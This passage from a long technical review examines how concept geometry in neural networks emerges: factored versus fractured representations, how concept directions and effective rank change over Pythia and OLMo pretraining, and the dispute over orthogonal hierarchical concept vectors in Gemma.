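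A linear regression could recover every factor's predictive vector from the activations. This result does not distinguish the two codes, because adding up the right entries of a joint code also gives the probabilities for a single factor. The number of dimensions is more informative. Shai and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and counted how many were needed to account for 95% of the variance. The count was about 100 for an untrained model, fell below ten early in training, and then settled at about 11.

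To locate each factor, the researchers generated sequences in which only that factor's symbols varied while the other four factors repeated a fixed series. They subtracted the average activation for each fixed series, pooled the results across many series, and took the leading principal components as the factor's subspace. They then compared the five subspaces in two ways.

One comparison uses only dimensions. If the subspaces share no directions, their separate dimensions should add up to the dimension of all the data pooled together. Before training, the sum was far larger than the pooled dimension. After training, the sum was 14 and the pooled dimension was 12, which Shai and colleagues interpret as approximate orthogonality. But the dimensions can add up even when the subspaces aren't orthogonal. For example, two lines that meet at 30 degrees span a plane, so their dimensions add up exactly.

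The other comparison does measure angles, using an overlap score. The score is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, and it ranges from 0 when they are orthogonal to 1 when the larger contains the smaller. The subspaces overlapped substantially in untrained models, which served as the null control. Training greatly reduced the overlap for all ten pairs of factors, but only in the first two principal components of each factor. Those two components capture most of the predictive vector, so the overlap fell where the theory predicts orthogonality.

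Factoring already appears in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. After training, the embeddings vary mainly in about 12 dimensions, the number needed to identify a token's five symbols. Each factor with three possible symbols needs two dimensions, and each factor with four needs three. Tokens that share a symbol for a factor group together along that factor's directions, although the model was never given the symbols. This pattern is absent before training.

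Some of this neatness probably comes from how a transformer makes predictions. It computes the logarithm of each token's probability, up to a constant, as a roughly linear function of the final activation. When the factors are independent, a token's probability is a product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms, one per factor. A factored activation can supply these terms directly. Shai and colleagues took their main measurements at the output of the last layer, where this influence should be strongest. However, the factored embeddings suggest the structure is not confined to the output.

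Shai and colleagues trained their models without a penalty on the size of the weights. Wang and colleagues' proof of perfect abstraction relies on such a penalty, so these models are evidence that factoring can also arise without one.

### Factoring too early

The researchers then made the factored code inadequate by replacing some tokens with random ones, which the model could not distinguish from genuine tokens. They varied the share of random tokens from 0.1% to 50%.

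An example with two factors shows why this links them. Each factor is equally likely to be on or off, and a token names both states but is random half the time. After a token for "both on", each factor is on with probability 0.75. Multiplying these gives 0.56 for both being on, but the correct probability is 0.625, because a genuine token is right about both factors at once. If the first factor turns out to be on, the token is more likely to have been genuine, so the probability that the second is on rises from 0.75 to 0.83, a link that a factored code cannot store.

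At every noise level, the models still collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to the factored code. With more noise, they later expanded into extra dimensions, and their predictions improved as they did. Even at 50% noise, the trained model's variance was spread more like the factored code's than the joint code's.

Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias, a built-in tendency of the architecture towards factored solutions. But the network may factor first simply because that reduces its errors fastest. In the theories of Saxe and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues, networks learn strong components before weak ones, and the interactions due to noise are probably weaker than the factors. The sequence also resembles the temporary peak in parallelism that Yang and colleagues predict, although Shai and colleagues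 did not measure PS.

On either explanation, a model can have a clean factored geometry while its predictions ignore real links between the factors. The same geometry can also occur when the predictions account for such links. In another experiment, the five factors formed a chain, and each factor's behaviour depended on the symbol from the one before. These factors were conditionally independent, so a factored code could support perfect predictions, and the trained model again used about ten dimensions. It is therefore impossible to tell from the ten dimensions alone whether the model learned how the factors depend on one another. The 95% threshold makes this harder, since a weak interaction could lie in the remaining 5% of the variance.

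*Orthogonal JEPA* (2026), a study of predictive models trained with a penalty that favours right angles, likewise warns that orthogonality does not by itself imply statistical independence or separate causal parts. A language model could have perpendicular subspaces for harm and for weapon words and still misestimate how often the two occur together.

Recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and carry a running state forward, partly reproduced the results on independent factors, so factoring is not unique to transformers, though it was sharper in them. A simple recurrent network 32 numbers wide needed about ten dimensions for 95% of its variance, while one 64 wide needed about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, also spread its variance over more dimensions, at a width of only 32. A simple network 256 wide had room for the whole joint code,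 but its representation was still closer to the factored code.

### The same image from two different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training tends to produce much less tidy representations. Under their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, a trained network often stores a single concept as several disconnected pieces (fracture), and concepts that should be independent often interfere with each other (entanglement). Either problem could be present even when the network's outputs are correct.

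Their evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the image. A researcher can draw the activation of each hidden unit in the same way, and so see everything the unit does.

The comparison uses Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by picking their favourites from 15 images at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated and recombined the networks that generated those favourites. Nobody set a target. Kumar and colleagues took the network that generated a picture of a skull, converted it into an equivalent network with ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two images were practically identical.

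The networks' internal representations were very different. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network had irregular patterns, and the symmetry appeared only at the output. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink, whereas changing the trained network's weights distorted the image. They found the same contrast for images of a butterfly and an apple.

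The skull network might have a factored code that looks disordered because each unit mixes several directions. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew the network's activations along their principal components, which made them only slightly more orderly. Changing the weights along random directions gave the same contrast as before, and networks with ordinary ReLU units were also disordered. These checks make a hidden factored code less likely, but the researchers judged the order by eye, on three pictures.

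Later studies of the same pictures suggest that gradient descent can do better under the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained what was left. More regular and symmetrical patterns appeared, but only in networks of a suitable depth, which differed from picture to picture. To score a network, they changed each weight slightly and had a vision-language model judge whether the object was still recognizable. Their method scored above zero on all three pictures, while three standard ways of removing weights scored zero on all of them. The score is rough, because a weight that hardly affects the image would also pass.

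In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept the networks' architecture but changed the training. They added a small second network to compress the first one's activations, and penalized the first network when the compression failed. This produced more symmetrical units for the butterfly, although the results varied with the random starting weights.

They also tested the penalty on a two-layer transformer learning division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In a typical run without the penalty, the model answered at least 99% of its training problems correctly within 1,000 steps but got almost none of the other problems right for tens of thousands of steps. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, the median model needed 98,000 steps to generalize. The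 best version of the penalty cut this to 8,000. Regular internal patterns formed gradually even in the typical run without the penalty.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Shai and colleagues present their findings as a reason for optimism about representations, in direct reply to Kumar and colleagues. But the two groups' training tasks differ greatly in how much a network gains by reusing what it has learned. Eight tokens from a set of 432 can form more than 10²¹ sequences, far too many to memorize, so tracking the five factors is the practical way to predict well. The skull network has only 65,536 pixels to match and is trained on all of them at every step, so it can draw the left and right halves separately without losing accuracy.

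The groups also measured different things. Shai and colleagues examined where activations lie, whereas Kumar and colleagues examined individual units and the effects of changing weights. A network could keep five factors in orthogonal subspaces and still compute one of them by several redundant routes. It would then be factored according to the subspace tests but fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense. Neither group ran the other's tests on its own networks.

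Both arguments become much weaker for large language models. Shai and colleagues suggest that large models are under even more pressure to factor, because they must fit so much into a limited number of dimensions. This is plausible, but their models had at most four layers and learned from data generated by five factors. Their method for finding subspaces also requires control over the process that generates the data, which nobody has for ordinary text.

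Kumar and colleagues rely on behavioural evidence. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could replace numbers at given positions in a list but not words in a sentence. These are a few trials on older models, and the results have other explanations. For instance, GPT-4o could be using the same editing procedure for both tasks and making errors with words because it strongly tends to write grammatical sentences.

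GPT-4 later solved the animal problem. Kumar and colleagues say that it may have unified its arithmetic, or that it may have covered more cases with the same fractured mechanisms. If failures count as evidence of fracture but successes do not count against it, behaviour alone cannot show whether a model's arithmetic is fractured.

There is still little direct evidence from inside larger models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. The search used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. It found 13 candidate shapes. A position within such a shape should predict more than any single feature does. Three of the candidates passed this test near their corners and four in their interiors, which the paper calls preliminary evidence.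 *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) reports that the contributions of variables that change over the course of a text add together, but lie in subspaces that are not orthogonal.

Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original hypothesis, now consider the evidence on large models mixed. They cite orderly structures for counting, colours and days of the week, but also note that GPT-5's instruction-following performance fell by 18.3% when prompts were reworded without changing their meaning. They suggest that models may have factored representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones of topics with little training data. Testing this would require tracking the geometry of common and rare concepts through real pretraining runs.

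## Concept geometry over the pretraining of real language models

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can repeat a measurement on each copy to see when a structure appears. Most of this work uses two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights, for 143,000 steps on the same text in the same order. The Allen Institute for AI trained the OLMo models, and also released enough information to reconstruct what text each model had been trained on by a given step.

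### Common and rare facts

That record lets researchers compare the geometry of common and rare knowledge. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. A model turns its activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") into a later activation from which it predicts the answer ("trumpet"). For each relation, the researchers approximated this computation with one linear formula estimated from eight examples. They then used the formula to edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". A relation's causality score is the share of such edits that work.

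They tested eight checkpoints of OLMo, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. The score correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together in the training text. In OLMo-7B, the average score was above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times. The smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,000. These thresholds held at every stage of training, so frequent relations were already linear at the first checkpoint, and some rare ones had not become linear by the last. Stars and their constellations, for example, appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the relation's causality score was 44%.

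The link between frequency and linearity is strong enough that a term's frequency can be estimated from how linear its relation is. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to do this on OLMo and then applied it to another model, GPT-J. The estimate was within a factor of ten of the true frequency for 65% of the answer terms, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's answer probabilities and accuracy.

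These findings support the idea that models represent well-covered topics more neatly than rare ones. But common relations may be easier for other reasons, and nobody retrained OLMo with different frequencies to check. The thresholds apply to formulas for looking up facts rather than to concept directions, so they may not hold for a property such as harmfulness.

### The first one per cent of training

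In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) looked for features without choosing them in advance. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder fitted to many checkpoints at once. Each feature has a separate direction vector at each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present. They applied the crosscoder to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints.

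Some features that respond to particular tokens already exist in the randomly initialized network and gradually fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000, which is 0.7% of the way through training. Feature directions also turn sharply at that point, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. After that, they rotate more slowly, and most new features last for over 60% of the checkpoints.

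*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a change at almost the same time in the readout, the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for each token. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganized most between about steps 500 and 1,600. In the same window, linear probes became able to sort its rows (one per token) into broad categories from the dictionary WordNet, such as nouns for animals. Both changes occur near the end of the period when Pythia's learning rate ramps up, so the training schedule may partly explain the timing.

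The readout makes it harder to tell from a model's answers when it learned something. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B wrongly scores "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues passed the same activation through the finished model's readout, "are" scored higher. The activation already encoded that the subject was plural, but the early readout did not yet use that information correctly. In small models that they trained from scratch, raising only the readout's learning rate closed this gap sooner.

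### Truth and grammar

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied when a model begins to separate true statements from false ones. They argue that this separation helps with next-token prediction because false statements tend to occur together, so a model that recognizes one can assign a higher probability to another. In a collection of labelled news articles, two events from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict.

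The researchers first trained a one-layer transformer on sequences containing two made-up facts, both correct in 99% of cases and both random in the rest. The model memorized the facts within 1,000 batches, but a linear separation between true and false appeared only after about 7,500 batches, and did so abruptly. When they made false sequences rarer, the separation took longer to appear, but it still emerged when only one sequence in 1,000 was false. It never emerged when there were no false sequences. A distinction that rarely matters in training may therefore appear in a model's geometry only later in training.

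The process was much more gradual in Pythia-6.9B. The researchers joined four statements about real facts, the first three either all true or all false, and trained a probe to distinguish the two cases. They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 by chance.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Truth probe AUC |
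|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The probe improved while the model was still memorizing facts, without the long delay seen in the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a real model keeps encountering new facts. The scores are also noisy. The untrained network scored 0.38 when it should have scored about 0.5, and late in training the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.78 before recovering.

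Simpler linguistic concepts become decodable earlier in pretraining. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked 12 linguistic concepts, including parts of speech, types of named entity and word frequency, through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They measured decodability as a probe's score minus the score of a control probe trained on random labels that stayed the same for each word. Decodability usually rose and then levelled off.

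They also measured which directions training was acting on by calculating how a small change to each activation, in any direction, would affect the next-token loss, the error that training reduces. Their "Concept Energy" measures how much more sensitive the loss is to changes inside a concept's subspace than to changes in a random subspace of the same size, minus the same quantity for the control probe. Unlike decodability, Concept Energy often peaked early and then declined, and about 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak.

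Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This order depends heavily on the measure of timing. The step by which half of the total Concept Energy has accumulated comes before the steepest rise in decodability for only four concepts in each model. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues also warn that high Concept Energy does not show that the model uses the concept.

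In a separate test on Pythia-410M, decoding of whether the subject was singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, but the model's choice of verb improved fastest around step 1,400. The readout of other Pythia models was reorganizing by step 1,400, so part of this delay may come from the readout, as in He and colleagues' example.

### Overall spread

Other studies measure the spread of all the activations together, without reference to any concept. Effective dimension is the number of directions the activations make substantial use of, as in Shai and colleagues' count of principal components. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used a smoother measure called effective rank. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the variance along each principal component,

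effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Variance spread equally over ten directions gives an effective rank of 10. If one direction holds half the variance and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective rank is 6.

Li and colleagues applied this mainly to the last token's activation in the final layer of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. Effective rank fell sharply while the learning rate was ramping up, then grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. The same pattern appeared in intermediate layers, and the largest OLMo-2 model they followed showed signs of a further expansion and contraction later.

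During the expansion, Pythia's predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in its training text more closely. Most of the improvement on factual trivia questions came during the contraction. After the contraction, the useful knowledge extended beyond the few dominant directions. When the researchers kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions dropped from 84% to 23%. Accuracy was 85% when they removed only those ten.

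They also followed Tülu 3.1, a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, through the training after pretraining. Effective rank rose during fine-tuning on example answers and during training on pairs of better and worse answers, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after reinforcement learning solved more than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. This is consistent with the model producing a narrower range of solutions, though the link to effective rank is only a correlation.

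The overall spread of a model's representations and the geometry of a particular concept can change independently. For example, a model that learns to distinguish hundreds of new topics may use more dimensions while its direction for harmfulness stays as parallel across conditions as before. Li and colleagues' phases are therefore not direct evidence about the parallelism score (PS).

### Comparison with the theory

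Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts that broad distinctions come before fine ones. In Pythia, simple features tend to come before complex ones. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with when each feature was strongest. Features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, whereas those that depend on wider context mostly arose after step 10,000. But a simple feature can also be very specific, such as a feature for one word. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that Pythia's features developed from detectors of particular tokens into detectors of whole grammatical classes, such as nouns formed from verbs. A direct test would check whether "animal" becomes decodable before "bird", and "bird" before "sparrow". The WordNet probes used by He and colleagues cover only the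 broad level.

Angles between related concepts provide a little more evidence. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six areas of morality, including care, fairness and loyalty, at 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B. Each probe separated moral sentences from matched neutral ones. The average cosine between the six probe directions rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell to 0.29. In the finished model it was about 0.26, compared with 0.01 for six unrelated concepts such as tense and topic. This could mean the model first learned what moral sentences have in common and then began to separate the six areas.

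The decline is too small to establish that. Each probe was trained on only 32 sentence pairs, and an earlier run without a fixed random seed produced false jumps between 0.28 and 0.38. The initial rise is also partly due to better probes. At step 0 they performed at chance, so their directions were essentially arbitrary.

Yang and colleagues predict that abstraction can peak and then fall. Several of the quantities above rise and then fall, but none of them measures abstraction. Only Reblitz-Richardson's cosines compare concept directions, and they compare different concepts, not one concept across conditions. The rise and fall in effective rank probably also has a different cause. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, the final contraction disappeared when they replaced the usual language-model loss with squared error, the loss that Yang and colleagues assume. None of these studies reports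 PS or cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) by checkpoint. Measuring them looks feasible, since Zeng and Wang's procedure for language models needs only activations from eight conditions.

The early factoring that Shai and colleagues saw in small transformers has no clear counterpart here either. Effective rank does collapse early in Pythia and OLMo-2, but the models' output is then repetitive and does not depend on the context, so the collapse is unlikely to reflect a separation of concepts. The moral directions became less orthogonal during early training. In contrast, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found that a direction that matters for unfamiliar tasks at first overlapped with the subspace for the training tasks five to nine times as much as a random direction would, and that this overlap later fell to chance level. This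 is evidence that transformers can learn orthogonality, but for tasks rather than named concepts.

### Rich or lazy pretraining

None of these studies shows that a large model's pretraining is rich or lazy in the theorists' sense, but they make the purely lazy extreme unlikely because internal features change a great deal. Ge and colleagues found that feature directions turn during training. *Basic facts about language models during training*, a report by the AI safety company Conjecture, shows that Pythia's weights move far from their random starting values. In every model size examined, the distribution of attention weights changed shape fairly suddenly around step 20,000.

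Testing for the rich limit would require training the same model several times with initial weights of different sizes, because the limit depends on very small initial weights. Large changes between checkpoints from a single run are not enough to establish it. The growth in effective rank during fine-tuning on example answers is consistent with either lazy or rich learning. Li and colleagues interpret it as a sign of lazy learning, but a network that was learning new features could also spread its activations over more dimensions.

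## Hierarchies of concepts: orthogonality, random controls and word statistics

Researchers have also looked for hierarchy in trained models, mostly in the readout, which holds one vector for each token. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that a model represents a narrow concept as the vector for a broader concept plus a refinement at right angles to it. On this account, the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a part that separates mammals from other animals, and the dog vector adds another part. The members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, form a simplex, which is a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and the equivalent higher-dimensional shape for more. Critics soon found similar patterns in random data, and a later theory derived much of the hierarchy from how often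 words occur near each other.

### Choosing how to measure angles

Park and colleagues study only the last step of a language model. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the context vector, as in Jiang and colleagues' analysis. Here the context vector is the final activation.

These scores do not determine the angles between token vectors. Someone could stretch all the token vectors along one axis and shrink the context vectors along it by the same factor. The angles between token vectors would change, but every score, and therefore the model's behavior, would stay the same. A claim about right angles therefore needs a reason for measuring angles one way rather than another.

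Park and colleagues give a causal reason. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors, such as the dot product, and it determines which vectors count as perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change whatever the value of the other, as with the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

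To estimate such an inner product, Park and colleagues whiten the token vectors. They subtract the average token vector from each one, find the principal components of the result, and divide each token's coordinate along a component by the standard deviation along it. In symbols, the whitened vector for token y is

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where γ(y) is the original vector, E[γ] is the average over the vocabulary and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix. After whitening, the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. A matching change to the context vectors keeps the model's probabilities the same.

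Whitening can change angles a great deal. Suppose the vocabulary has a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. Two tokens at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

### Animal, mammal and dog

Adding a concept's vector to the context vector should make the concept more probable and change nothing else. Park and colleagues also require the relative probabilities of words within the concept to stay the same. For example, adding the animal vector should make animal words more likely without favouring dogs over eagles, so every animal word must have the same dot product with that vector. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of 0 with it. Park and colleagues scale the vector so that its dot product with each animal word equals its squared length.

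Suppose the animal vector is (3, 0, 0), the mammal vector is (3, 2, 0) and the dog vector is (3, 2, 1). Their squared lengths are 9, 13 and 14. Adding these vectors, or the differences between them, to the context vector changes the words' scores as follows:

| Next word | Animal | Mammal | Mammal − animal | Dog − mammal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | +9 | +13 | +4 | +1 |
| cat | +9 | +13 | +4 | −13 |
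| eagle | +9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding mammal − animal shifts probability from other animals to mammals without affecting cars, so this vector is the direction for the contrast between mammals and other animals. The animal vector does not affect this contrast, since it raises dogs and eagles equally. Under a causal inner product, a vector that has no effect on a contrast is perpendicular to the direction of that contrast, so the animal vector is perpendicular to mammal − animal. In the example, (3, 0, 0) · (0, 2, 0) = 0. By the same reasoning, dog − mammal, or (0, 0, 1), is perpendicular to the mammal vector. The vectors mammal − animal and dog − mammal are also perpendicular to each other.

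The animal and mammal vectors themselves are far from perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.83, because the mammal vector contains the whole animal vector. Siblings such as mammal and bird should also have a positive cosine, because both contain the animal vector.

The argument for simplices is similar. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no direction along it could make fish more probable without changing the ratio of mammals to birds. A model that can set the three probabilities freely must therefore place the vectors at the corners of a triangle.

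Both results assume that vectors exist that meet the definition exactly. Park and colleagues do not expect training to produce such vectors. They expect the dot products to cluster closely around the ideal values, and they can measure how closely.

### Tests on WordNet categories

WordNet arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. Park and colleagues used the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that have at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, which has 256,000 tokens and 2,048-dimensional vectors. For each category, they estimated a vector using a form of linear discriminant analysis that finds a direction along which the category's words have a high average and little spread.

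Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. They scored words by their dot product with this vector, divided by the vector's squared length. The other 30% of the category's words scored close to the predicted value of 1, while random words scored close to 0. When the researchers reassigned the token vectors to words at random, the held-out words also scored about 0, so the words in a WordNet category do share a direction in the trained model. The results for noun categories were much the same in LLaMA-3-8B.

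Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the plant-to-animal direction to a context vector. On average, the log odds of animal words against plant words would rise by 5.1, while those of reptile words against mammal words would fall by only 0.06. However, the standard deviation of the second figure was 1.2, and an increase of 1.2 in log odds more than triples the odds. The predicted independence therefore holds on average but not for each pair of words. The calculation is also a limited test of behaviour, because the change in log odds is just a dot product between the added direction and the difference of two token vectors, and the same words were used to estimate the direction and to measure its effect.

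To test the main prediction, they calculated the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors, such as animal and mammal − animal. The cosines were close to 0 for nouns and verbs in Gemma and for nouns in LLaMA-3. When they centred the token vectors without whitening them, the cosines for Gemma's nouns were no longer close to 0.

### Nonsense categories and untrained vectors

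Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that these results would appear by default. They ran the original code on categories that should have no hierarchical structure. One test used five categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, the first beginning with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. Another used words for emotions. They also replaced Gemma's token vectors with untrained, random ones. In each case, the plots showed much the same right angles as for animals. The categories of unrelated objects and the random vectors also produced simplices.

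Part of the explanation is that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.022, which corresponds to an angle about 1.3 degrees from a right angle. Whitening makes the vocabulary vary equally in all directions, so two tokens chosen at random typically have a cosine of about this size whatever the model has learned, provided their vectors are of similar length. Particular pairs, such as "dog" and "cat", can still have a much higher cosine.

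Golechha and colleagues also note a gap in the definition of a causal inner product. The definition requires causally separable concepts to be perpendicular but allows other concepts to be perpendicular too, so an inner product that made every pair of different concepts perpendicular would qualify.

Their simplest example has six tokens, a to f, with six-dimensional vectors, which whitening can make exactly perpendicular. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". Let each token vector have length 1. By Park and colleagues' definition, the lant vector is then a and the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3, so

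blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The invented hierarchy satisfies the theorem exactly, although its categories are meaningless. (Golechha and colleagues add the three token vectors without dividing by 3. The first line would then give 1 − 3 = −2, but the conclusion holds once the vectors have the right lengths.) Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues argue that the relations would still hold approximately, with errors of order 1/√n.

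Simplices are even easier to produce. Three random points almost never lie on one line, so they form a triangle. Likewise, any modest number of random points in 2,048 dimensions will form a simplex, so finding one is almost no evidence about the model. Park and colleagues' theory predicts more specifically that the words of each category gather at that category's corner of the simplex. In a reply to the critics, lead author Kiho Park acknowledges that the words are slightly dispersed in practice.

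The two-dimensional plots are also weak evidence. A commenter on the post by Golechha and colleagues noticed that the plots showed the same words used to calculate the axes. Mammal words were therefore bound to score high on both the animal and mammal axes, just as words in a nonsense category would on theirs. The commenter also found that the code seemed to subtract the animal component from the vertical axis, which would make the two axes perpendicular by construction.

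The emotions are a less convincing counterexample. Golechha and colleagues expected joy words to have negative values on the sadness axis, because the two are opposites, but the values clustered around 0. Park and colleagues' theory predicts this, since every word outside a concept should have a dot product of 0 with its vector. Random vectors would give the same result, so the plot isn't evidence for either side. Kiho Park calculated a separate vector for joy, which the critics had not done. Its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. The hierarchical account predicts a positive cosine for two kinds of emotion.

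### What the shuffled control answers

Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the team added several to the published version. One replaced each parent with a random category, which moved the cosine between parent and refinement far from 0. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that high dimensionality alone does not explain their result.

They are right, but the random parents in the control fail the test because they are nearly perpendicular to the child. The test requires a parent vector p to be perpendicular to c − p, where c is the child vector. If p and c are themselves perpendicular and have the same length, the cosine between p and c − p is −1/√2, or about −0.71, because p appears in both with opposite signs. A pair passes only if the component of c along p equals p, and unrelated vectors have almost no component along each other.

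Set inclusion can produce that overlap. All the words in the mammal category are also in the animal category, so the same token vectors contribute to both estimates. The six-token example also relies on this. When Park and colleagues shuffled Gemma's token vectors but kept the categories' word lists, the cosines stayed near 0, so the right angle between parent and refinement appeared without any meaningful hierarchy. After shuffling, a child category might contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

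They responded by drawing a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer entirely contained in its parent's. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Sampling accounts for the −0.2, even though it is far outside the range for two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. If each concept vector is a plain average of unrelated token vectors and the child has a third of its parent's words, the expected cosine is −0.19, because the parent's average has a large component specific to its own sample and the child's sample includes only some of those words.

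Real animal words share a large common component, so two samples of them give nearly the same animal vector. The model learned this shared component, which explains why the real cosines stay near 0. The control therefore refutes the claim that whitening and high dimensions produce the whole result.

Orthogonality is weaker evidence that the refinements (each child's vector minus its parent's) follow a hierarchy of meaning. If the children don't overlap and together cover all of the parent's words, the parent's average is the weighted average of the children's averages. The weighted average of the refinements is then 0, so their weighted average dot product with the parent is also exactly 0 for any set of vectors. Park and colleagues note that linear discriminant analysis gives vectors similar to plain averages. Only the closeness of each individual cosine to 0 is informative.

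Even that might not distinguish mammals from a random half of the animals. The average of that half would be close to the average of all animals, and the small difference between them would probably be nearly perpendicular to the animal vector. Held-out words from the half would also score near 1. A more demanding control would use random subsets of animals as false children.

The similarities between siblings are better evidence. In Gemma, the cosine between two category vectors tends to be higher when the categories are closer in WordNet, including for siblings with no parent–child overlap. After shuffling, sibling vectors become nearly perpendicular. The trained token vectors therefore reflect which categories are related.

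### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain this similarity by how often words appear near each other. They counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. Let P_ij be the share of the counts that belongs to words i and j, and P_i and P_j the words' overall shares. The association between the two words is

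M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)).

The association between two words is 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they appear together more often. The distance between two words in WordNet is the number of steps between them along the tree. Average association falls with distance d approximately as 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), which gives 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two and 0.05 at three.

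Word2vec, an older method, gives each word a single vector based on the words near it. Earlier work showed that these vectors follow the strongest eigenvectors of M. So if association depends only on distance in the tree, the tree determines the vectors' principal components.

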